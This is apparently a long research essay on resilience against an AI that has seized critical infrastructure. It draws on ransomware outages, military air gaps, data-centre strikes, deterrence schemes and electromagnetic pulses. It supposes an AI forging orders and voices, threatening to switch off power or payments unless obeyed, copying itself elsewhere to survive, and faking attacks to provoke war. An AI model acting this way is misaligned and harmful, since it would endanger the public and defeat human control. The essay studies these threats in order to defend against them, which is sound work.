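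Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, lost its computers for much longer. Ransomware struck in the early hours of 14 May 2021, and the same day the HSE shut down its whole network, including systems the attack had not reached. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), commissioned by the HSE's board, describes staff relying on pen and paper, mobile and analogue phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff couldn't look up a patient's earlier ones. The state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that radiotherapy stopped at five centres and that the HSE arranged urgent care in private hospitals. The technology news site The Stack reports that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

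In February 2024, ransomware spread through software that Romanian hospitals shared, and the national cybersecurity chief, Dan Cimpean, took more than 100 hospitals off the internet. Investigators found 26 of them infected. Doctors asked laboratories for results on paper and registered patients in offline spreadsheets, according to Business Today's *No screens, no systems*, which draws on BBC reporting.

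The largest of these outages was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing usually couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them in person. Some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta still cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it had lost track of where its crews were and nobody could work that out on paper fast enough.

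| Case | Time without normal systems | What people managed meanwhile | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Under six hours for most customers; at least two months of restricted operation | Normal supply once staff had reset the substations | A few hours without power for 225,000 customers | Kessler; SANS and E-ISAC; CISA |
| Maersk, 2017 | Ten days | 80% of normal volume | $250–300 million | iTnews |
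| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Weeks or months, depending on the system | Anything from a near-standstill to normal production | About $71 million | Briggs; Hydro |
| Irish health service, 2021 | 130 days until every server was working | Most emergency care; much planned care stopped | €51 million in 2021, without staff time | Comptroller and Auditor General |
| Romanian hospitals, 2024 | About five days for most | Care on paper, with no reported deaths | Weeks of retyping records, and some data lost | Business Today |
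| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours to more than a week | Varied widely | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | Parametrix |

Snabe gave the 80% figure in a speech praising his employees, so it may be a little high. The Irish total leaves out a lot, including the hours staff spent typing up paper records afterwards. The HSE later estimated that better security would cost another €657 million over seven years.

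### Why manual fallback worked

In Ukraine and at Hydro's smelters, the equipment could run without the network that had failed. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, by the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, explains that Hydro's production lines weren't directly connected to its office computers, so most factories could carry on, though not for long without order books or customer lists. Maersk's cranes and ships also still worked, and its staff mainly had to replace missing information.

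The staff also had to know what to do. Some Romanian doctors said the country's hospitals had gone digital recently enough for staff to remember the older methods. When ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026, its emergency rooms stayed open, and its doctors had practised treating patients with the computers down, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*. However, all 35 of its clinics closed. The Irish health service had not ranked its clinical systems by importance, so at first its technicians could not concentrate on the most urgent ones. Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency game instead lacked a list of what to switch off.

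Manual work gives people time to make repairs, but repairs need a clean copy to start from. Hydro rebuilt from backups that were independent of its main IT platform, and most Romanian hospitals had fairly recent copies of their data. Maersk recovered the central directory of its network by luck, because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline before the malware could reach it. In Ireland, six days after the attack, the attackers released the key that unscrambled the files. PwC thought that without the key, recovery would have taken considerably longer and much data might have been lost for good.

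All these organisations also had help from people whose computers still worked. Irish patients went to private hospitals, and the Irish army helped organise the response. Microsoft sent specialists to Hydro's plants in Norway and Hungary. A British, Dutch and Indian team from the consultancy Deloitte checked more than 1,200 rebuilt Maersk servers in ten days. Hydro's plant depended on the local office-supply shop, where staff bought nearly all the printers and paper.

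### What a general seizure would take away

An AI that had seized a country's key systems would remove much of this help at once. Private hospitals would also be working on paper, and the office-supply shop might not be able to take card payments or restock. Specialists would have too many clients. Phones may be the biggest loss, because people in Norway and Ireland used mobiles to organise the manual work. Substation crews would be unable to trust calls that the AI might have forged.

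The number of machines to repair would grow much faster than the number of people able to repair them. If each of the 8.5 million computers that CrowdStrike crashed needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, 100,000 technicians could repair them all in under three eight-hour days. Microsoft said those computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. If every Windows machine needed the same repair, the same technicians would need more than 260 working days, or about a year. Checking a computer for a hidden AI would probably take longer than 15 minutes, and the technicians' own computers would need checking first.

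An AI might also choose its targets more carefully than these attackers did, and it would have little reason to release a decryption key. PwC considered the Irish attack relatively simple, and said it could have been much worse if the attackers had gone after medical devices, destroyed data instead of encrypting it, or hit the system that managed Covid vaccinations.

However, a seizure would probably be patchy, so some neighbours could still help, especially those with older equipment. People would also be more willing to improvise in a national emergency than for an employer. The Irish review repeatedly notes how far staff went beyond their normal duties. But staff could hardly keep that up for months, and many would have families to look after in the same emergency.

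### Power and water

The Ukrainian companies kept supplying their customers for at least two months while running their networks under restrictions. A grid under manual control could therefore probably deliver most of its normal electricity for weeks, as long as power stations kept running and their operators could talk to each other. Outages would last longer, because a crew would have to drive to each fault.

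Staffing would be the main limit. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. A company with 300 unstaffed substations would need 1,500 people to watch them all, so it would staff the most important ones and send crews around the rest. The attackers in Ukraine disconnected 30 substations at the company with the most detailed published record of the attack. Crews could visit that many in an evening, but a national grid has thousands.

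SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to stock spare parts, arrange help from other companies, and be able to run parts of the grid as separate islands while repairing the rest. Islands would be the most useful of these in a general seizure because they don't depend on anyone outside them.

Waterworks may be the easiest key systems to run by hand while they have electricity. Operators can start pumps and turn valves on site, and test the water with portable kits. Hackers interfered with a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, and Arkansas City, Kansas, had a cybersecurity incident at its treatment plant in September 2024. Both utilities switched to manual operation and supplied water without interruption. But these were small systems. A large city controls hundreds of pumps and valves from one room, and would need many more workers to travel between sites and operate them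 by hand. It would also need regular deliveries of treatment chemicals. If the electricity failed, the water in a typical system's storage tanks would last about a day.

### Hospitals

Hospitals have the most practice at working by hand. More than 65 cyberattacks disrupted patient care in the United States between January 2022 and September 2026, and five of the outages lasted more than a month, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). Hospitals usually keep emergency care going and postpone planned treatment. In November 2026 the University Hospital of Guadeloupe put off surgery and suspended some cancer treatment after a suspected ransomware attack (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*). Cancer treatment also suffered in Ireland. Modern radiotherapy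 machines need software to aim the beam, and staff can't replace that software with paper forms.

The best estimate of how much a hospital can do on paper comes from Hannah Neprash and two other health economists, who studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They found that patient numbers fell by roughly a fifth in the first week. Deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A hospital can therefore treat most of its patients by hand, but less safely. The hospitals in the study could send ambulances elsewhere, which would be much harder if every hospital in the region were on paper.

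Hospitals working on paper also fall further behind every week. Tests take longer, discharges are late, and paper forms have no automatic prompts to alert nurses to missing answers. The Irish auditor found that hospitals later had to enter the clinical information into their computers and that some data was permanently lost.

### Payments and food

A labour dispute closed most of Ireland's banks from May to November 1970, and people went on writing cheques that nobody could cash. The cheques passed from hand to hand almost like banknotes. Pub landlords and shopkeepers, who knew their customers, judged whose cheques were good. The economy kept going, but Ireland had plenty of small shops, and people were used to paying on paper.

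A modern country would find it harder to run payments by hand. In Sweden people use cash for only about one purchase in ten, and a supermarket cashier knows very little about a customer's finances. Cash in people's wallets might cover essential shopping for several days or a couple of weeks. After that, employers would have to pay wages, and banks would have to know how much money each customer had. An AI that had altered account records would cause more trouble than one that had only switched off the card machines, because banks would have to agree on the last trustworthy copy before reopening.

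Food shops depend on tills, refrigeration and daily deliveries. In July 2021 an attack on an American software supplier disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop. Its shelves were full, but it closed most of its roughly 800 shops, some of them for days. The British retailer Marks & Spencer kept its food shops open after a cyberattack in April 2025, but it had to track stock by hand and threw away more food. It expected the attack to reduce its annual profit by about £300 million.

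In October 2026 hackers attacked more than 700 French supermarkets and raised fridge temperatures to spoil tonnes of food, according to The National. Anyone who noticed quickly could have moved the food or packed it in ice, and fridges that staff could adjust only by a dial on the unit would have been safe. Most supermarkets hold only a few days' stock of fresh food, so deliveries matter more than tills. Maersk's experience suggests that people can keep a large share of freight moving for ten days with paper records, although lorry drivers who can't pay for fuel would soon have to stop.

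### Forgetting how

The retired Hydro employees and the Romanian doctors had learned their jobs before the computers arrived. If 5% of staff leave each year and nobody trains their replacements in the old methods, the share who know those methods falls to 0.95ⁿ after *n* years, or 60% after 10 years and 36% after 20. The actual decline would probably be faster because the people who remember are mostly the oldest.

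People who stay can lose skills too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an operator who only monitors a machine gets little practice at taking over from it, and usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. In a 2014 experiment, airline pilots who had used autopilots for years could still fly fairly well by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising faults. A grid operator might similarly remember how to close a switch but struggle to decide which one to close.

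There is some evidence that AI has the same effect. In a 2025 study, experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI. A few months after the introduction, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may also have changed.

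Companies are also giving AI agents more of their work. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on managing AI risks, cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they used agents at least moderately, while only one in five had mature rules for governing them. The survey leaves out companies that use no AI, so the share using agents among all companies is lower. Companies that use AI also don't all depend on it. A company whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails could stop tomorrow, but one that had dismissed its schedulers and let agents plan its deliveries would have nobody left to take over the planning.

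In 2018, more than 90% of Maersk's orders already came through the internet. Snabe expected that once every document was digital and ships sailed themselves, human effort would no longer be able to make up for an attack.

### Preparing to do without computers

Officials have started to ask organisations to plan for long outages. In October 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan how they would keep working without IT and to keep those plans on paper. It had handled 204 nationally significant attacks in a year, up from 89 the year before. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has advised them since 2023 to prepare for four weeks or longer without essential technology. Four weeks would not have covered Ireland's outage, but few hospitals had planned for anything close to that long.

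Many organisations rely on duplicate systems instead, such as a second server that takes over when the first fails. These work well against a broken disk or a power cut, but two servers with the same software can crash together, as happened at many companies in July 2024. An intruder who can gain control of one can probably gain control of the other. Paper files are a safer backup because they don't depend on the same software.

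The Nordic countries, which have moved furthest from cash, are now trying to keep it usable. A brochure that Sweden sent to every household in late 2024 recommends keeping enough cash for at least a week, in different denominations. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target for shops to accept cards for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel when the network is down. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay cash in shops in October 2024. Finland recommends that people keep some cash at home. An article published by the European Central Bank in 2025 puts the amount for Finland, Austria and the Netherlands at €70 to €100 per person, enough for about three days.

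After the Ukrainian attack, Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed research into replacing some vulnerable digital links in the US grid with analogue devices and switches that people operate by hand. Congress approved this as a pilot programme in 2019. The Energy Department has since promoted a related approach called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers start with the worst physical damage an intruder could cause, then add something that prevents it, such as a mechanical valve that opens at a certain pressure whatever the software commands. Such a valve would work as well against an AI as against a human hacker. But most of this work protects particular machines, and running a whole region by hand would also require people who have practised it.

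Jackson recommends keeping manual or older ways of running infrastructure in case the AI becomes untrustworthy, even though they cost money and are less efficient. He gives similar advice to individuals, such as keeping some savings in an account that their AI agent can't access. He also has an argument for governments that care more about economic competition than about rogue AI. If accidents become common, a country that loses less to each one could eventually benefit more from AI than the country that developed it first.

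### Would preparation make a shutdown more likely?

The less harm a shutdown would do, the lower the probability of disaster needed to justify it. If hospitals, shops and utilities had prepared well enough to halve the harm, the probability needed would also halve, for example from 2% to 1%. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, and probably earlier, which matters a great deal if the AI is still spreading.

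The hospital cases offer some support for this. Cimpean disconnected more than 100 hospitals when 26 turned out to have the ransomware, and the HSE switched off the whole Irish network within hours. Both could expect doctors to keep treating patients. An official who knew that patients would die as soon as the systems were disconnected might have waited for more information.

But neither the Irish nor the Romanian decision shows that the disruption caused by a shutdown mattered most. Ransomware is easy to recognise, because it scrambles files and leaves a note demanding money. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped a test with almost no disruption, but let it continue because they didn't see the danger. Making shutdowns less disruptive would help officials who suspect something is wrong but fear the consequences of acting, though it would do little for people who haven't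 noticed a problem.

Making shutdowns less disruptive might also lead to more false alarms. Working by hand is less safe, so each unnecessary shutdown of a hospital network would probably cause some deaths. People might also hand more work to AI if they believed they could always go back to doing it by hand. Regular drills would reduce both problems, because people would learn how much harm a shutdown does and whether the fallback still works.

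An AI that controlled the power or the payments system could also threaten to switch it off unless people obeyed. Preparation would weaken this threat, because a town that could run its own pumps and pay in cash for a few weeks could refuse for that long.

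## What could armed forces with isolated networks do?

A town with its own pumps might hold out against an AI's threats for a few weeks. An army could probably do more, because it has its own generators, radios, vehicles and food, and keeps some of its most important computers off the internet. After a seizure, soldiers might be the largest organised group still able to act together. But armies train mainly to fight other armies, and an AI running in other people's data centres may have no troops.

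### Which systems are isolated

The American military has separate networks for secret and top-secret information, and computers on them can't browse the public internet. The separation is only partly physical, because much of the secret traffic travels encrypted over commercial lines. An AI that controlled those lines probably couldn't read or forge the messages, but it could block them.

Nuclear forces have stronger protection. Officers in underground launch centres control America's land-based missiles through dedicated buried cables, and until 2019 one of the systems that carry nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Oscar Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nuclear command systems "can be thoroughly air-gapped", but this is a claim about what is possible. The American system also relies on early-warning satellites, radars and aircraft, and the military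 is replacing its oldest parts with modern digital equipment.

A missile submarine on patrol is probably the hardest force for an AI to reach. It hardly ever transmits, and it receives orders by very low-frequency radio, which penetrates a few tens of metres of seawater at most and carries very little data. At 300 bits a second, a generous figure, sending the 405-gigabyte file of the AI model Llama 3.1 would take more than 340 years. A short false order would take only seconds, so an AI would do better to deceive the crew than to try to copy itself aboard. British submarines also carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the British state has been destroyed.

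Intruders have breached isolated networks before. They got into American classified networks in 2008 with an infected memory stick, and into the network of an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant with the Stuxnet worm.

The systems an army uses for pay, food and transport are far more exposed. American forces keep most of their logistics and personnel records on unclassified networks that connect to the internet and to contractors. In 2014 a Senate committee reported that hackers linked to China had broken into contractors of the military's transport command at least 20 times in a year, and that the command knew about only two of those intrusions.

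Bases also buy nearly all their electricity from civilian utilities. According to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, Chinese hackers kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 affected organisations, including 13 gas pipeline operators. An AI with similar access could ignore the launch centres and cut off the fuel, trains and phone lines that other units need.

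### AI behind the air gap

By 2026 the American military was using AI in its classified work. According to Georgia Tech, it used AI, especially Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and operational support in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in strikes on Iran. Its AI requests usually go to a secure Amazon cloud that holds secret government data. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though many analysts may have been checking them in parallel.

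The military would find it hard to stop using these systems immediately. After the Trump administration fell out with Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still intended to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that the Pentagon also has a $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Only commercial providers can currently manage computing on the scale that modern armed forces want, according to *Clouds of war* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

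An air gap keeps out an AI that tries to enter from the internet. It helps less if the armed forces have already installed a copy of the same model on the isolated network. The two copies couldn't communicate, but they would have identical weights, so whatever made one act against its operators might affect the other. A force preparing to resist a rogue AI would therefore also need to be able to operate without its own AI.

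Some governments have promised not to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision itself. The 2022 pledge is stronger because it also covers the information behind the decision. Even a president with sole authority to launch could be misled by false radar data. Neither promise included a way for other countries to verify it.

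### Working without satellites

Armed forces expect a capable enemy to jam their satellites and data links, so they practise working without them. Soldiers learn to navigate by map and compass. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after a gap of nearly a decade. Ships rehearse radio silence and signal to each other with lamps and flags. High-frequency radio can cross an ocean without a satellite because the upper atmosphere reflects it. In Ukraine, both armies have gone back to wired field telephones and couriers because the enemy can locate a radio when it transmits.

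Officers also learn to act when they have lost contact with headquarters. Commanders tell a unit what to achieve and why, and the unit decides how, so it can carry on if its radios fail.

Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, showed what such methods might do against an opponent with much better electronics. The retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, who commanded the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle courier so that American listening equipment couldn't intercept them, and then sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise. The simulation may have overstated his success, since critics say it let his small boats carry missiles that would have been too heavy for them.

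Couriers work best for plans made in advance. A motorcyclist averaging 50 kilometres an hour needs 12 hours to carry a message 600 kilometres, while an AI could change its plans in seconds. Soldiers could still act at many sites at once if orders sent days earlier had set the time.

### Guarding and running key sites

Soldiers might be most useful for connecting the people who run essential services. Substation crews working by hand can't trust a telephone that the AI might control. A soldier with a military radio at each substation would give the crews a separate channel, and soldiers could also protect them and bring them fuel.

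There wouldn't be enough soldiers to guard every site. Britain has a plan, Operation Temperer, to put up to 5,000 troops on the streets after a terrorist attack so that armed police are free for other work. If each round-the-clock post needs five soldiers, keeping two guards at a site would take ten, so 5,000 troops could cover 500 sites. The high-voltage network in England and Wales alone has more than 300 substations. If the whole regular army of about 70,000 did nothing else, it could cover about 7,000 sites, including waterworks, hospitals, telephone exchanges and fuel depots.

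Soldiers have also stood in for civilian workers. During the British firefighters' strikes of 2002 and 2003, about 19,000 service personnel fought fires, many using fire engines from the 1950s. In October 2021, about 100 military drivers helped deliver petrol when Britain was short of tanker drivers. These were jobs soldiers already knew or could learn quickly. Armies have few people who can run a refinery or balance a national grid, so they would mostly help the civilians who can.

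### Seizing a data centre

Soldiers could walk into most data centres in their own country and switch off the servers. This would be much more effective than cutting the grid connection, because data centres have backup power. Soldiers could also preserve records showing where the AI had sent copies of itself. They would need to bring people who know which machines to disconnect.

American law would complicate this, because the Posse Comitatus Act generally stops federal troops from enforcing civilian law. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, covers rebellions and serious domestic violence, and Congress didn't write it with computers in mind. A governor could more easily send the state's National Guard, but only to buildings in that state.

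Troops might fail if the AI controlled armed drones or had persuaded people to defend the site. Governments could then consider bombing the site, and they might also consider bombing a data centre abroad.

### What happened to the data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) reports that data centres in Iran have also been hit. In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

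The March strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out damaged more equipment. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Amazon had restored five services at each, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. A rogue AI couldn't have used those servers either, and replacing servers takes much longer than copying a file.

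But the data could be moved. Amazon told customers to switch to other regions, and the Emirates relaxed strict rules to let some organisations send their data abroad. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that other data centres in the same zone can take over when one fails, usually seamlessly. A rogue AI on a commercial cloud might get the same protection by default.

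Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers lost data permanently. Presumably they had no copies elsewhere. A strike could therefore destroy an AI that existed in only one place, but an AI that expected an attack would probably copy itself to other places.

Iran also seems to have attacked without knowing what was in the buildings. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military activity, but Just Security notes that it is unclear how bombing them would do that. Nobody has published evidence that the American military was using those sites. Data centres are hard to hide, as Chapple says, but from outside, one running a rogue AI looks like one running a bank's systems. Governments would need help from cloud companies to tell them apart, and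 the companies' own records might be false.

Bombing would also be expensive. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so destroying 10 gigawatts would mean losing at least $500 billion of equipment. Banking apps in the Gulf stopped working after the strikes, and a government that bombed its own data centres would cause similar outages for its citizens. It would also destroy computers that its armed forces rely on.

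### The threat to bomb

The best-known argument for attacking data centres is about AI that a rival country is still building. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. The country that built it might dominate all the others or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat might slow everyone down. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

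The sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, tampering with models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. Delaney's list extends to assassinating researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say sabotage is feasible because leading AI projects need huge data centres that give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. The Wall Street Journal reports that officials in the Emirates have suggested building underground anyway, which would add to an already enormous cost.

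Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the odds of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, the odds give about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. These are personal judgements, but they show how a plan that depends on several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to work.

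Many of the critics doubt that governments would know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is about how little rivals can see of each other's projects. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival has taken down the grid to test the exact threshold.

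Their reply is fairly convincing about a race between governments, but less useful once an AI has escaped. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, notes that such schemes assume outsiders can detect AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. If outsiders miss that chance, there may be no government left to deter. An AI that expected its opponents to destroy it anyway would have little reason to give in to threats.

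Preparing for MAIM could still make it easier to stop a rogue AI. Delaney suggests that supporters of the scheme should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and war plans drawn up in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take alarm. The American Security Project instead wants at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030. Those defences make sense against Iranian drones, but an AI that had taken control of them could use them against the soldiers sent to stop it.

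In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience would help against a rogue AI regardless of what other countries did.

### An electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer left missile strikes out of his RAND paper because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. Of the three methods he assessed, only the electromagnetic pulse would require armed forces.

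A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from the air below. These electrons curve through the Earth's magnetic field and produce an intense burst of radio energy, too brief for people to notice. Long wires pick up the most energy. A slower pulse follows and can damage long power lines and transformers.

Vermeer's benchmark for the strongest field is 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a metal part one centimetre long would pick up about 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronics. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth, so the same part inside would pick up about 50 volts. Large data centres tend to be built roughly this way, so the equipment a government most wanted to destroy might be the best protected.

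One explosion at an altitude below 100 kilometres could affect more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer estimates that the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the air needs time to recover between pulses, and nobody knows how long.

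Delaney cites a belief that a few explosions could set American AI development back by years. He and Vermeer may both be right, because they have different goals in mind. Developing AI requires a working grid for months, and a few explosions might wreck it. A rogue AI only has to survive, which it could do for a while on generators inside shielded buildings.

Vermeer thinks a pulse would make sense only if four conditions held.

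| Condition | Why it might not hold |
|---|---|
| The pulse disables enough electronics on the ground | Buildings and surge protection weaken it by an unknown amount |
| Enough suitable warheads and missiles are available | Data centres in one country might need only a few, but a worldwide pulse would need hundreds |
| It harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to fight back | The AI might have shielded robots or stored copies, while people would have lost power and communications |
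| It doesn't provoke a nuclear counterattack | It would look like the start of a nuclear war |

Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially worldwide. The first may be impossible to check without setting off a warhead. An American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but it could not show the effect on a modern data centre. If officials knew where the AI was running, he thinks cutting the power there would probably be a better choice.

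### How other nuclear powers might read it

On a Russian or Chinese radar screen, American missiles launched to produce an electromagnetic pulse would look the same as missiles launched to destroy cities. Vermeer says the United States would need to talk to other governments first and convince them of its intentions. Even its allies might retaliate if it crippled their infrastructure without warning.

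Warnings don't always reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be an American missile from a submarine, possibly one meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse, and President Boris Yeltsin's officers activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never got to the crews. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same weakness when discussing sabotage between rival AI powers, saying that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word".

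That incident involved one rocket in peacetime, and the Russians had working phones. After a seizure, a government might have to explain 150 launches over lines that the AI could block or imitate. Ordinary bombing would be less alarming, but a strike on a data centre in China would still be an attack on a nuclear power. UNIDIR notes that cloud services run across borders, so a country trying to cut off an enemy's computing power might have to strike neutral states too. A rogue AI could choose to run on servers in countries that other governments would not risk bombing.

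An AI might also try to start a war by faking an attack. In November 1979, screens at the American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile launch because a training program was running on the live system. Officers checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and stood down within minutes. The check worked because the radars didn't depend on the faulty computer. Military planners could preserve that kind of independence now, for example by making sure no single network or AI model handles all the warning data.

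### Forged orders and empty stores

An AI that could forge orders might use the armed forces instead of fighting them. On 20 July 1944, officers who had tried to kill Hitler announced that he was dead and ordered troops to seal off the government quarter in Berlin. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the troops, obeyed until the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put him through to Hitler by telephone. Remer recognised the voice and turned his men against the plotters. AI can now imitate voices well enough that a similar call would be weak evidence of who was speaking.

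Codes are a better test of whether an order is genuine. If a commander holds a sealed sheet of random six-digit numbers and crosses each one off after use, a forger has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the next number, however intelligent it is. But an AI that controls the line could intercept a genuine order and change its wording while keeping the code. The most important orders would need a code calculated from the text, or a courier. Codes also don't help if the AI has deceived the general who sends the order.

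Isolated units would also run out of supplies. Under American doctrine, a combat brigade, usually about 4,000 soldiers, should carry roughly three days' worth. A nuclear submarine makes its own power, air and fresh water, but food limits most American missile patrols to about eleven weeks. Units in their own country could take food and diesel from nearby shops and depots, but that would leave less for the hospitals and waterworks they were guarding. Once those stocks ran out, they would need working farms, refineries and lorries, and civilians willing to run them.

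## How long would an AI need people, and what leverage would that give them?

A rogue AI would need civilians to make its chips, maintain its data centers and keep its electricity flowing. If enough of them refused, the AI would eventually stop running. Their leverage would depend on how soon the hardware would fail without them and how soon robots could do the work instead.

### One data centre without people

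Suppose everyone who works at or supplies a large data centre stopped work on the same morning while an AI still controlled the software. The AI could do the control-room jobs itself, such as moving work off a faulty server or disconnecting a suburb to balance the grid. But it couldn't replace a pump or climb a pylon without a suitable robot.

Very little would go wrong inside the data centre on the first day. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, and traced most of them to hardware. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene in a major way only three times. A data centre that only runs copies of a finished model would cope even better, because a broken server would stop one copy, whereas a single fault in training can halt thousands of chips.

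The power supply would be more vulnerable. Coal-fired stations would stop within a day or so without people to move coal from the stockpile. Nuclear operators would shut down their reactors before leaving, and an AI would struggle to restart them because their controls are largely isolated from outside networks. Coal and nuclear stations produce about a third of American electricity. Gas-fired stations, dams, and wind and solar farms can run unattended for longer. An AI that controlled the grid could disconnect homes to save the remaining power for its data centres, so many people would probably lose power before the AI did.

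Over the next month, unrepaired faults would add up. If a site's power supply averages one fault a year that only a repair crew can fix, the chance of getting through *t* years without one is e⁻ᵗ, which is 92% for a month, 37% for a year and 5% for three years. Large sites often have more than one power line, which would help, but the grid supplying them would also deteriorate without crews. Backup generators would cover outages only briefly, since a diesel engine that runs continuously needs an oil change every 10 to 20 days.

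Cooling might fail sooner than the power. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and servers shut down within minutes if the cooling stops. During record heat in July 2022, cooling failed at Google's and Oracle's data centres in London, and both companies had to switch off some of their machines. Data centres have spare chillers, so an unattended site would survive the first breakdown, but each breakdown would leave it with one fewer spare.

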